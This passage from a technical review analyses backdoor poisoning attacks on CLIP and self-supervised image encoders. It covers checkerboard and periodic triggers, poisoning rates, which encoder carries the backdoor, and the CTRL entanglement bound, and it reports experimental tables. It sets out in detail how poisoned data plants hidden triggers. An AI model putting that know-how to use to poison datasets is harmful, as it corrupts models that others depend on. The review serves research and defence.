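This is 0.6 for one caption, 0.79 for three and 0.997 for 300. The sketch shows that varied captions do more than repeat the same training signal, though it leaves out the negative pairs, which push the image away from other images' captions.

In a backdoor attack the images vary too. One shows a beach, another a kitchen, a third a bus, and all have the checkerboard and a caption about basketball. The encoder already learns from many clean pairs to match beaches with captions about beaches, and the 300 poisoned images have only the checkerboard in common. The encoder could memorise each poisoned image separately, but learning to place any image with a checkerboard near captions about basketball lowers the loss on all 300 pairs at once. This hardly raises the loss elsewhere, because clean images do not contain the pattern.

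CLIP learns by aligning images with text, and the poisoned pairs exploit this alignment. The attack does not require augmentation, because CLIP does not learn by matching two crops of one image.

An experiment from 2026 tested directly which encoder carries the backdoor. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced the attack and then swapped encoders between the poisoned model and a clean one. They measured how often triggered CIFAR-10 images came out as the target class:

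| Image encoder | Text encoder | Triggered images classified as the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9 |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99 |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100 |

The 9.9 per cent is about chance for ten classes, so the backdoor is entirely in the image encoder, as Carlini and Terzis intended. The evidence is less conclusive for training from scratch, because Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished CLIP. A text encoder already trained on 400 million captions may be harder to backdoor than one that has just started training.

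Xiang and colleagues also reproduced an attack that poisons only the captions. The text encoder still did not carry a usable backdoor, and success stayed near 0.1 per cent in all four combinations. By adjusting the text encoder's weights directly, they did create a backdoor in it that succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time. Carlini and Terzis mention that they also attacked the text encoder successfully, so changing the image encoder is probably the easier solution but not the only one.

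### The similarity of triggered images

Carlini and Terzis found that adding the checkerboard to unrelated photographs makes their embeddings similar. In a model trained on data with 0.01 per cent poison, pairs of images with the checkerboard had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. The checkerboard largely determines the embedding, even though it covers half a per cent of the image.

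They turned this comparison into a measure called the backdoor z-score. It expresses the rise in similarity in units of the normal spread:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[f(T(u))\cdot f(T(v))\right] - \operatorname{mean}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}{\operatorname{SD}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are random images, $f$ is the image encoder, $T$ adds the trigger, and SD is the standard deviation. The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance instead, which must be a slip. The paper describes the gap of 0.68 as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 and a variance of about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores reported for successful backdoors are between 5 and 6.

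The z-score varies less from model to model than the attack success rate does, so Carlini and Terzis needed only eight models per setting instead of 32. To justify using it in place of the success rate, they show that the chance of two images belonging to the same class rises exponentially with their similarity.

They go too far, though, in saying that the score "directly measures attack success rate". It measures whether triggered images lie close to each other, which they could do in a part of the embedding space far from any picture of a basketball. When Huang and colleagues mapped the embeddings of a poisoned CLIP model, the triggered images formed a tight cluster well away from the clean ones. A high z-score therefore shows that the encoder has learned to react to the trigger, but a test with a classifier is needed to show that the reaction leads to the target class.

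### Where the patch goes and how large it is

Using this measure, Carlini and Terzis compared a checkerboard always placed in the upper left corner with one placed at a random position in each image. They expected the fixed position to work better because it is easier to learn. With 75 poisoned images it did, with a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for random placement.

Above about 300 poisoned images, the random-position backdoor overtook the fixed-corner one. More poison strengthened the fixed-corner backdoor only slightly but made the random-position one far stronger. The random-position backdoor also worked equally well wherever the checkerboard appeared at test time, whereas a backdoor trained on one corner weakened when the patch moved. The paper calls the reversal surprising and does not explain it. Perhaps a fixed corner lets the encoder learn a narrow rule about that corner,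 while random positions force it to recognise the pattern itself, which takes more examples. That would explain the better performance on moved patches, but not obviously the higher score overall.

With 75 poisoned images and the patch in the fixed corner, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had no effect, but a 4-by-4 patch, which covers 16 of the image's 50,176 pixels, produced a backdoor. The effect grew with patch size up to 16 by 16 pixels, then levelled off, and may have declined at 32 by 32. The 2-by-2 squares in the 2022 defence's CIFAR-10 experiments are not comparable, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller and each square covers about fifty times as large a share of the image.

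### A backdoor that a linear probe may miss

In targeted poisoning, the linear probe misclassified the chosen image in exactly the models where the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder was not, and this difference remained unexplained.

The gap may arise because the zero-shot classifier compares images with sentences, and the poisoned pairs pulled the triggered images towards sentences, while the probe is trained on clean photographs. If triggered images lie near the words for basketball but away from the photographs of basketballs, the zero-shot classifier will label them as basketballs and the probe may not. This fits the separate cluster that Huang and colleagues saw, but it does not explain why targeted poisoning, which also works through captions, showed no such gap.

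Xiang and colleagues found no gap in their reproduction either. Over three runs, the backdoor succeeded 100 per cent of the time with zero-shot classification and 99.98 per cent with a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. But their backdoor was much stronger than the one with a 50 per cent success rate, and they used only ten classes, so a gap could still appear with weaker poison and a thousand classes. The backdoor can also fail in other uses of CLIP. In a test of image-text retrieval, where the model ranks items by how well text and image match, its success rate with the same poisoned encoder was only 0.01 per cent.

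### Late layers and attention heads

Several groups have looked for the backdoor inside the image encoder. They worked mainly with vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads exchange information between the squares, and then a small network called an MLP processes each square separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so researchers can split the final embedding into a sum of contributions and see which ones a trigger changes.

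*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of the model several attacks affect. Small patches mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several of the late layers. This makes sense because a patch occupies only a few squares of the image and attention has to carry its influence to the rest, while a whole-image pattern is already present in every square. Some heads in the last layer kept their original functions, such as responding to colour or location.

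A smaller case study supports the same conclusion. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C^2 Attack*, fine-tuned one CLIP encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images with a BadNets backdoor. For four attention heads in the late layers, they listed the five concepts that best described what each head responded to, with and without the trigger in the images. Adding the trigger left 17 of the 20 concepts unchanged in the clean encoder but only 6 in the backdoored one. Those 6 included all five concepts for a single head in the last layer.

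These lists are crude, since they include "minibike" and "bedclothes" although CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, and four heads are a small sample. Hu and colleagues also planted their backdoor with false class labels during fine-tuning, not with captions. Still, both studies found the change late in the network. That would fit the idea that early layers can already detect a high-contrast checkerboard, and that poisoning mostly changes how later layers respond to it. Neither study shows whether this is true of the ResNet-50 that Carlini and Terzis attacked, which has a different architecture.

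Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, instead attribute CLIP's vulnerability primarily to its encoding of features beyond the patterns that predict a dataset's classes. An encoder that captured less irrelevant detail would then be harder to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis's finding that larger image encoders are easier to backdoor is at least compatible with this. But the two explanations address different parts of the question. The encoder has to detect the checkerboard before training can attach a meaning to it, and the captions are what lead it to place the checkerboard with basketballs.

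### The attack repeated, with false captions and true ones

Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack in 2025 and got a much higher success rate. Many links in Conceptual Captions had expired by then, so they trained on 2.3 million pairs, with "banana" as the target. They poisoned 0.01 per cent of the data, about 230 images, and their ResNet-50 model classified every ImageNet test image with the patch as a banana. Its accuracy on clean images was 17.0 per cent, which is low for CLIP but normal for so little training data.

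The captions are a likely reason for the rise from 50 to 100 per cent. Huang and colleagues used templates such as "a photo of a banana", and the zero-shot classifier compares images with sentences of the same type. Their poison therefore moved the embeddings of triggered images almost exactly to the text embedding that the classifier uses for bananas. Carlini and Terzis had assumed that their backdoor attacker would not know the classifier's sentences. The two studies also used different target classes and optimisers, so the templates may not account for the whole difference.

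The type of image encoder also matters. Huang and colleagues report that the patch succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on a vision transformer, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times the earlier rate. At 0.1 per cent, five other triggers, including a colour filter and a faint periodic signal, succeeded 67 to 98 per cent of the time on the ResNet-50 and 12 to 96 per cent of the time on the transformer.

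Such an association may even arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in the original, unpoisoned dataset that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03 per cent of the data, three times the rate of the patch attack. They then computed a pattern designed to make any image match this caption. Pasted onto ImageNet photographs, it succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time on their own model, and a pattern computed for a public model trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time. These success rates are weaker evidence of a backdoor than those for a planted trigger, because an optimised pattern can also fool a network that has no backdoor. But an accidental backdoor is plausible, because the repeated pictures give the encoder the same kind of training data as an attack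 would.

The clean-label attack, which puts the checkerboard only on images whose captions already mention bananas, is the most informative of their experiments for the wider question. With 0.07 per cent of the training data poisoned, roughly 1,600 images, the backdoor succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time on the ResNet-50 but only 19.0 per cent on the vision transformer. The reason simple clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers mostly fail should apply here too, since most of these pictures presumably show a banana. A ResNet-50 can still learn the backdoor without false captions, though using them reduces the number of poisoned images needed by a factor of about seven in this comparison.

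## 2021 to 2022: image-only training compared with other self-supervised methods

In the clean-label attack on CLIP, captions still described what the marked pictures showed. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) removed the captions entirely. The attacker can only add a trigger to pictures of one class and publish them. Every picture with the trigger then belongs to that class, although nothing in the dataset names the class.

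### Half the Rottweilers

Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 127,000 training images. In each experiment they picked a target class, such as Rottweilers, and a trigger, a square that looks like a blurred four-by-four grid of random colours. The square measures 50 by 50 pixels, covers about 5 per cent of the image and has ten times the area of Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard. They pasted it at random positions on half of the target class's images, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5 per cent of the training set.

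They trained an encoder on the result, froze it, and fitted a linear probe with 1 per cent of the labels, about 13 images per class. These images were clean, and none had served as poison. They then pasted the trigger on all 5,000 validation images and counted the false positives, meaning images of other classes that the probe classified as Rottweilers. They ran the experiment with ten pairs of class and trigger, and the classes included tabby cats, ambulances and gas masks.

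They compared six training methods. Three match two views of an image: MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, which is related to BYOL but also pulls one view towards the ten nearest neighbours of the other. The remaining three use different tasks. In Jigsaw, the network works out the order of an image's shuffled tiles. In RotNet, it predicts how far an image has been rotated, the task Hendrycks and colleagues used. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in an image after three quarters of it has been hidden.

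| Method | Accuracy on clean images after poisoning (%) | False positives on triggered images, clean encoder | False positives on triggered images, poisoned encoder | Share of the 5,000 images, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1 | 23 | 461 | 0.5, 9.2 |
| BYOL | 61.6 | 15 | 1,442 | 0.3, 28.8 |
| MSF | 60.1 | 13 | 830 | 0.3, 16.6 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2 | 47 | 58 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| RotNet | 20.3 | 49 | 63 | 1.0, 1.3 |
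| MAE (fine-tuned) | 64.6 | 13 | 82 | 0.3, 1.6 |

The attack worked, but even with BYOL, fewer than a third of the triggered images were classified as the target class. Fifty of the 5,000 images already belong to that class and so cannot be false positives, but excluding them changes the shares by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Training the probe on 10 per cent of the labels raised false positives to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. Labelling more clean images therefore makes the victim's classifier more accurate but also more vulnerable to the backdoor.

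The number of false positives also varied widely around these averages, depending on the target class. BYOL produced 289 when the target was vacuum cleaners and 3,682 when it was gas masks. MSF produced 2,520 for ambulances but only 14 for Rottweilers, one fewer than without any poison. Each class had its own trigger, so we cannot tell whether the class or the trigger caused the variation.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, repeated the attack with the same ten pairs and got about 50% more false positives, with 703 for MoCo v2 and 2,080 for BYOL. The increase could be due to their different probe training or their more accurate BYOL encoders. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) did a broader re-test of this attack and several successors in a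 single framework, and found that the success of such attacks can depend heavily on the dataset.

### A cheap way to match two views

Saha and colleagues argue that detecting the trigger is an easy way for the encoder to satisfy the loss, because the trigger is rigid and looks nearly the same in two views of a Rottweiler, even though pose, scale and background may differ. They add that because the trigger appears only with Rottweilers, the model comes to associate it with them, so at test time a lorry image containing the trigger scores highly as a Rottweiler. In an earlier version of the paper, they had instead blamed crops that leave the trigger in only one of the two views, but they dropped that explanation after a control experiment.

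For MoCo v2, a rough calculation shows how much the first step is worth. The queue holds 65,536 negatives, of which about 328 carry the trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. An encoder that knows nothing about a marked Rottweiler has to pick its partner from 65,537 candidates. An encoder that detects the trigger and nothing else can narrow them down to 329:

$$\log 65{,}537 \approx 11.1 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \log 329 \approx 5.8$$

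The loss on that image falls by about 5.3, since a feature present in a share $p$ of the images reduces the loss by $\log(1/p)$. Recognising Rottweilers, which make up 1 per cent of the images, would reduce it by only 4.6, and is much harder than recognising a coloured square. These figures assume that both views contain the trigger and that the encoder separates marked from unmarked images perfectly. Even then, the encoder needs other features to find the partner among the 329.

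However, the calculation can't explain why BYOL, which has no negatives to rule out, had the strongest backdoor of the six. In BYOL, the trigger can only help by giving the two views something in common, which makes one view's embedding easier to predict from the other's.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, had already shown that contrastive training can learn an easy feature common to both views at the expense of other features. In one experiment, they pasted a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine fixed places and trained SimCLR on these images. As they increased the number of different digits, the embeddings became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A supervised network trained on the same images with ImageNet labels was hardly affected.

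In another experiment, each training image contained two digits, one of them always 20 by 20 pixels. When the second digit was the same size, a linear probe on SimCLR's embeddings recognised the first with 98.7 per cent accuracy. When the second was 60 by 60 pixels, accuracy on the first fell to 24.9 per cent, not far above the 16.6 per cent of an untrained network. With supervised training, it stayed at 99.1 per cent. A lower temperature helped SimCLR, but accuracy on the small digit still dropped once the other was large enough.

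The third experiment most closely resembles a backdoor attack. Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra channels, next to red, green and blue, and exempted these channels from augmentation, so both views had the same number. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning anything useful about the picture. Changing the batch size or the contrastive loss did not help. In a preliminary test, BYOL had the same problem, but a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was much less affected. This difference fits the view that training a network to match views makes it especially prone to shortcuts.

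How easily the encoder can tell images apart also influences which features it learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that an encoder can minimise the InfoNCE loss while suppressing features. Its experiments used images that vary in colour, texture and shape. When a high temperature made the images easy to tell apart, the encoder represented colour well but texture and shape poorly. Colour is an easy feature in the sense that a linear classifier can read it even from a network with random weights. The coloured squares of Saha and colleagues may be similarly easy.

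These experiments support the first step of their explanation better than the second. In them, the easy feature crowds out the harder one, but a backdoor needs the two to stay associated. In maps of the poisoned encoders' embeddings, the triggered images form a cluster close to clean images of the target class, whereas in a clean encoder they are spread evenly over the map. If the trigger had simply replaced the dog in the embeddings of the marked pictures, triggered lorries would form their own cluster, perhaps far from any clean Rottweiler image.

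### The same trigger on every class

Saha and colleagues tested the second step by removing the link between the trigger and the class. They pasted the trigger on a random 5 per cent of all training images, about 6,500, and trained MoCo v2. Triggered images should then no longer be assigned mainly to one class, so they measured overall accuracy instead of false positives. Accuracy on triggered images was 41.7 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for a clean encoder.

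The paper describes the drop from the untargeted attack as much smaller than the drop from the targeted one. That is true at 1 per cent poisoning, where the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 31.8 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, about as much as the untargeted attack, but with a tenth as many poisoned images. At both rates, the trigger does far more damage per poisoned image when it always appears with the same class.

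The average of five triggers is misleading, though, because one trigger lowered accuracy from 46.5 to 30.6 per cent. Without it, the average loss would have been about 2 points, and another trigger had no effect. If a rigid pattern is always an easy way to match views, the encoder should learn every trigger, whatever classes it appears on. It clearly learned one of the five. The others may have been harder to detect, or the encoder may have detected them without this disturbing the rest of the embedding.

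### Resistant, or too weak to backdoor?

Of the six methods, those that match views acquired a backdoor and those with other tasks did not, as Saha and colleagues had expected for Jigsaw and RotNet. Augmentation invariance may not be the cause of this difference, because Jigsaw and RotNet reached an accuracy of only about 20 per cent. An encoder that barely distinguishes Rottweilers from lorries may have no distinct Rottweiler region in which to place a triggered lorry. The two methods' 58 and 63 false positives are close to the 50 expected if the images were spread evenly over 100 classes.

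In a stronger attack, reported in the earlier version of the paper, Saha and colleagues poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 images of the target class and trained the probe on all the labels. The extra labels raised the accuracy of Jigsaw and RotNet to between 45 and 48 per cent. Averaged over the five class-trigger pairs, MoCo v2 then had 2,383 false positives and BYOL 3,292, while Jigsaw had 29 and RotNet 35. (The paper gives 2,463 for BYOL, but that average leaves out two of the pairs.) The original result was therefore not due to a probe with too few labels to pick up a backdoor. It could still be due to Jigsaw and RotNet having weaker encoders, because extra labels improve only the probe, and MoCo v2 reached 68 per cent accuracy with the same labels.

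To separate weak features from the training objective, one can look at weak encoders that do match views. Tejankar and colleagues did this when they tested unfinished BYOL encoders at several stages of training:

| Passes through the data | Accuracy on clean images (%) | False positives, Rottweiler target | False positives, ambulance target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 73 | 68 |
| 40 | 43–44 | 392 | 66 |
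| 60 | 53 | 3,145 | 285 |
| 100 | 61 | 2,690 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 66–67 | 1,927 | 896 |

At 27 per cent accuracy, partway through training, BYOL looks as resistant to the backdoor as Jigsaw, although its objective doesn't change during training. With ambulances as the target, the backdoor is still missing at 43 per cent. The failure of the attack on Jigsaw and RotNet is therefore only weak evidence that invariance causes the vulnerability. It is still some evidence, because a partly trained BYOL encoder has also had less time to become invariant, and the table doesn't show whether its resistance comes from that or from the quality of its other features.

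With 10 per cent of the labels, the trigger reduced the accuracy of the poisoned RotNet encoder from 40.6 to 26.6 per cent, but that of a clean one only from 40.1 to 34.6. Poisoning had clearly made RotNet more sensitive to the trigger, yet the extra mistakes did not fall into the target class. The trigger was probably a shortcut here too. The square turns with the image and its colours are not symmetrical, so its orientation reveals the angle that RotNet has to predict. RotNet seems to have learned the trigger without connecting it with Rottweilers, either because it does not match views or because it has no good representation of Rottweilers.

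### Masked autoencoders

The MAE is a better comparison in one respect, because its accuracy of 64.6 per cent was the highest of the six. But it had done poorly with a linear probe on so few labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled images. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and may erase a backdoor. The MAE also used a vision transformer, while the three view-matching methods used a ResNet-18. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that either the fine-tuning or the lack of view matching could explain the low count, and leave the question to future work.

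Tejankar and colleagues provided much of the missing comparison by attacking MoCo v3, a view-matching method, on the same type of vision transformer as the MAE. A linear probe on MoCo v3 gave 1,709 false positives. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same 1 per cent of labels reduced them by more than half, to 686, but a fine-tuned MAE still had only a seventh as many, at 98.

If fine-tuning had weakened both backdoors by the same factor, the MAE would have started with about 240 false positives. This estimate is rough because the MAE's average covers four target classes and MoCo v3's covers ten, and because the MAE was fine-tuned for 90 passes and MoCo v3 for 30. Fine-tuning also does not always weaken a backdoor much. After Li and colleagues poisoned a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, it classified only 18.1 per cent of triggered images correctly, compared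 with 53.3 per cent of clean ones.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, avoided the problem by using linear probes throughout. They trained an MAE on 20 ImageNet classes, with the trigger on most images of one class, or 4.5 per cent of the dataset. They also tested CAE, a related method that hides half of the image and predicts a compressed code for the missing parts. They suspected that masking hides the trigger during training, so besides the single patch of Saha and colleagues they tried nine copies of it. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that the probe assigned to the target class, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes:

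| Encoder and trigger | STL-10, clean encoder | STL-10, poisoned encoder | CIFAR-10, clean encoder | CIFAR-10, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, one patch | 15.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| MAE, nine patches | 17.5 | 97.7 | 57.0 | 98.9 |
| CAE, one patch | 11.7 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| CAE, nine patches | 12.5 | 15.7 | 34.5 | 52.0 |

The first row suggests that fine-tuning was not the main reason for the MAE's resistance, because a single patch had little effect even with a frozen encoder and nine times the poisoning rate. The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to interpret, because the model assigned half of the triggered images to the target class even without poisoning.

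The result in the second row refutes the strong form of the claim about invariance. An MAE never compares two views, yet with nine patches it acquired an almost perfect backdoor on both datasets. A rigid trigger may also be a shortcut for reconstruction, since a network that has learned the pattern can fill in its hidden parts from a visible corner.

Results from MoCo v3, which hides no part of the image, give the masking explanation some support. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five patches instead of one on each poisoned training image, its false positives rose only from 1,709 to 1,997. For the MAE, three patches were enough to raise the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 96 per cent. But masking can't be the whole explanation. A 50-by-50 patch usually touches 16 of the squares into which an MAE divides the image, so the chance that all of them are hidden is only about 1 per cent. CAE also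 hides less of the image than the MAE does, yet it was no easier to backdoor with a single patch.

The nine-patch attack is also cruder, with patches covering about 45 per cent of the image. Its success depended on the pattern of the patches. Plain white squares failed completely, while one of the coloured triggers succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time on STL-10 but never on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, nine patches did no better than one, with a success rate of about 19 per cent.

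These comparisons suggest that training an encoder to match views makes it much easier to backdoor with one small patch and little poison, although encoders trained without view matching can also be backdoored. The best evidence is the comparison between MoCo v3 and the MAE, because neither architecture nor low accuracy can explain the gap between them.

### Rottweilers and other dogs

On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned all the Rottweiler images, 0.1 per cent of the dataset. With MoCo v2, the number of triggered images that the probe classified as Rottweilers rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2 per cent of the 50,000 validation images. The five classes with the most false positives on triggered images were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Staffordshire bull terrier.

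This makes sense if the encoder has learned to place the trigger among dogs. The training data have no labels separating Rottweilers from Dobermans. The probe learns that boundary later, and a triggered image may fall on either side of it. An attack success rate that counts only Rottweilers therefore underestimates how far the trigger has moved the embeddings, especially in datasets with many similar classes.

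An attacker can also target such a group from the start. Saha and colleagues spread the same amount of poison over ten kinds of cat, from Persian cats to jaguars, marking a tenth of the images in each class. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. Egyptian cat had 1,538, followed by tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561.

The target does not have to be a class in the original training set. Tejankar and colleagues put the trigger on 700 pictures of a single dish, such as chicken curry, and added them to ImageNet-100. They trained BYOL on the mixture and then fitted a probe for Food101, a dataset of 101 dishes. On average over four dishes, the probe assigned 3,127 of the 5,050 triggered test images to the target dish, compared with 28 for a clean encoder. That is a higher share than the same attack achieved on ImageNet-100's own classes, possibly because every picture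 of the dish in the training data carried the trigger, whereas half of the Rottweilers in the ImageNet-100 experiments were clean.

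## 2022 to 2023: how matching two views ties the trigger to the target class

The Rottweiler experiments explained poorly why the encoder places marked images near the target class and not in a region of their own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full explanation, which is now the usual one. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) presents it as the field's central observation that a trigger which persists across several views can become a stable cue in embedding space.

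Their attack, CTRL, needs no more access than the Rottweiler attack did, but its trigger is a faint periodic pattern that covers the whole image and is too weak for a person to notice in the poisoned pictures. Every random crop contains part of this pattern, whereas a crop can miss a patch. Flips and moderate colour changes also leave the pattern largely intact.

### Multiplying out a match

Take a photograph $x$ of a cat and add the trigger $r$ to get the marked photograph $x_*$. Li and colleagues assume that the embedding of the mixture is a mixture of embeddings:

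$$f(x_*) = (1-a)\,f(x) + a\,f(r)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and the mixing weight $a$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training takes two views of the marked cat and raises the similarity of their embeddings. If a plus sign denotes the second view, its embedding is $(1-a)f(x^+) + a f(r^+)$. The similarity is the dot product of the two sums, which multiplies out to

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = \underbrace{(1-a)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}_{\text{cat with cat}} + \underbrace{a^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)}_{\text{trigger with trigger}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]}_{\text{cat with trigger}}$$

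At $a = 0.3$, the cat term has weight 0.49, the trigger term 0.09 and the two cross terms together 0.42. Suppose the encoder matches cat with cat and trigger with trigger perfectly, but the trigger is at right angles to the cat. The total similarity is then 0.58. Only the cross terms can raise it further, and it reaches 1 only when the trigger points in the same direction as the cat.

Every marked cat exerts this pull. The cats differ but the trigger is always the same, so the best position for the trigger's embedding is near the cats' average direction, much as an image with many captions about basketball ends up near the concept of basketball. The training data contain no marked lorries, but at test time the embedding of a marked lorry is $1-a$ parts lorry and $a$ parts trigger, and the trigger part now points towards cats.

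A control experiment from the Rottweiler study shows that the cross terms are not the whole story. Saha and colleagues found that the attack fails if the trigger is visible in one view only. The formula seems to predict otherwise. Matching a marked view with an unmarked one gives

$$(1-a)\,f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + a\,f(r)\cdot f(x^+)$$

which still has a cross term, with weight 0.3 in the example. The likely reason for the failure is that $a$ is not fixed, because training also determines how much the trigger contributes to the embedding. A trigger in only one view makes the views differ, and the encoder can remove the difference by ignoring it. When both views contain the trigger, the trigger term rewards the encoder for keeping it. A backdoor would then need the trigger term to keep the pattern in the embedding and the cross terms to tie it to the class.

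### When the trigger is too strong

Li and colleagues turn the identity into a lower bound. Suppose training has raised the similarity between two views of a marked cat to at least $1-\varepsilon$. The cat term and the trigger term cannot exceed their weights, so the cross terms have to supply the rest, which gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2a(1-a)}$$

Now take a marked lorry $\tilde{x}_*$ and a clean cat $x$. Their similarity is $1-a$ times that of lorry and cat, plus $a$ times that of trigger and cat. Li and colleagues assume that the embeddings of a lorry and a cat are at right angles on average, so the first part vanishes and

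$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)\right] \ge a - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-a)}$$

They call this similarity the entanglement of triggered and target-class images. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numbers are:

| Mixing weight $a$ | Weight of the cross terms | Least similarity of trigger and cat | Least similarity of marked lorry and cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
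| 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The bound is highest near 0.78 and then falls sharply. At 0.95, the trigger term alone has a weight of 0.90, so the trigger makes two views of a marked cat match almost perfectly, and training gains little by bringing the trigger closer to the cat. A weak trigger fails because it hardly moves the lorry. In their 2023 follow-up, Li and colleagues explain that an insignificant trigger connects the marked images only weakly with each other, while a dominant one leaves too little of the class's own features to connect them with clean images.

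The theorem shows only that the guaranteed minimum of entanglement first rises and then falls with $a$. Li and colleagues conclude that entanglement itself does the same, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. At 0.95, a marked lorry could still lie among the cats, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Experiments are needed to test whether entanglement itself falls.

### What the derivation assumes

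The bound depends on linear mixing and on the alignment and uniformity that Wang and Isola described.

Linear mixing is the weakest of these assumptions. Li and colleagues say that it holds approximately for some encoders, but they do not test it on their own. It also fits badly with embeddings of length one, which the rest of the proof uses, because a weighted average of two different embeddings of length one is always shorter than one. So if the cat, the trigger and the marked cat all have embeddings of length one, and the marked cat's embedding is exactly a weighted average of the other two, the cat and trigger embeddings must already point the same way, which is what the proof is meant to show.

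Scaling the average back to length one fixes this, but it makes the pull much weaker. Suppose two views of the clean cat have a similarity of 0.9, the trigger is the same in both, and $a$ is 0.3. Raising the similarity between cat and trigger from 0 to 0.5 increases the match from 0.53 to 0.74 in the original formula, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 after rescaling. If the two cat views already matched perfectly, raising that similarity would not increase the rescaled match at all. The trigger therefore moves towards the cat only because random crops of a cat differ and the trigger is a reliable feature they share. This is close to the shortcut argument of Saha and colleagues, but it also gives a reason for the trigger to stay near the class.

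Without any form of mixing, the argument doesn't establish how an encoder would represent a lorry with the pattern. The encoder could learn to recognise the combination of cat and pattern, or memorise the marked cats one by one, and it would then still represent the marked lorry as a lorry.

Li and colleagues assume perfect alignment for the trigger, $f(r)\cdot f(r^+) = 1$, so that augmentation does not affect it. Their augmentations were cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey, but not blurring, which is common in contrastive training and damages fine patterns. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, added random blur to the training of a SimSiam encoder on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6 to 1.0 per cent. Li and colleagues found that random noise had a similar effect. The attack withstood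 noise of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, but at 25 levels its success rate dropped to 16 per cent, while accuracy fell by only 2.1 per cent. When augmentation destroys the trigger, the trigger term and the cross terms both disappear.

Uniformity implies that in many dimensions the embeddings of two unrelated images are nearly at right angles. The proof relies on this for lorries and cats, but the loss also pushes different cats apart, and applying the assumption to the cats conflicts with the result. If the trigger has a similarity of 0.76 with every marked cat, the marked cats must have an average similarity of at least about 0.58 with each other, so they cannot also be nearly at right angles. The bound therefore requires classes to be spread out while the images within the target class stay together. Useful encoders behave roughly this way, but the uniformity assumption does not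 state it.

Sun and colleagues see the push as an obstacle to the attack, because it separates the marked images, which weakens their shared link to the trigger. In their SimCLR experiments on CIFAR-10, neither CTRL nor the patch attack brought the average triggered image very close to the average target-class image. A trigger they optimised against a simulated victim did bring the two averages close, and the loss spread its poisoned images less evenly. But the optimised trigger also differed from CTRL's in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the push.

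### Counting the neighbours

To measure entanglement directly, Li and colleagues looked at which clean images lie around a triggered one. They took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten augmented views of each, or 80,000 in all. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all ten classes and found the 100 views closest to each in embedding space. The entanglement ratio is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the target class:

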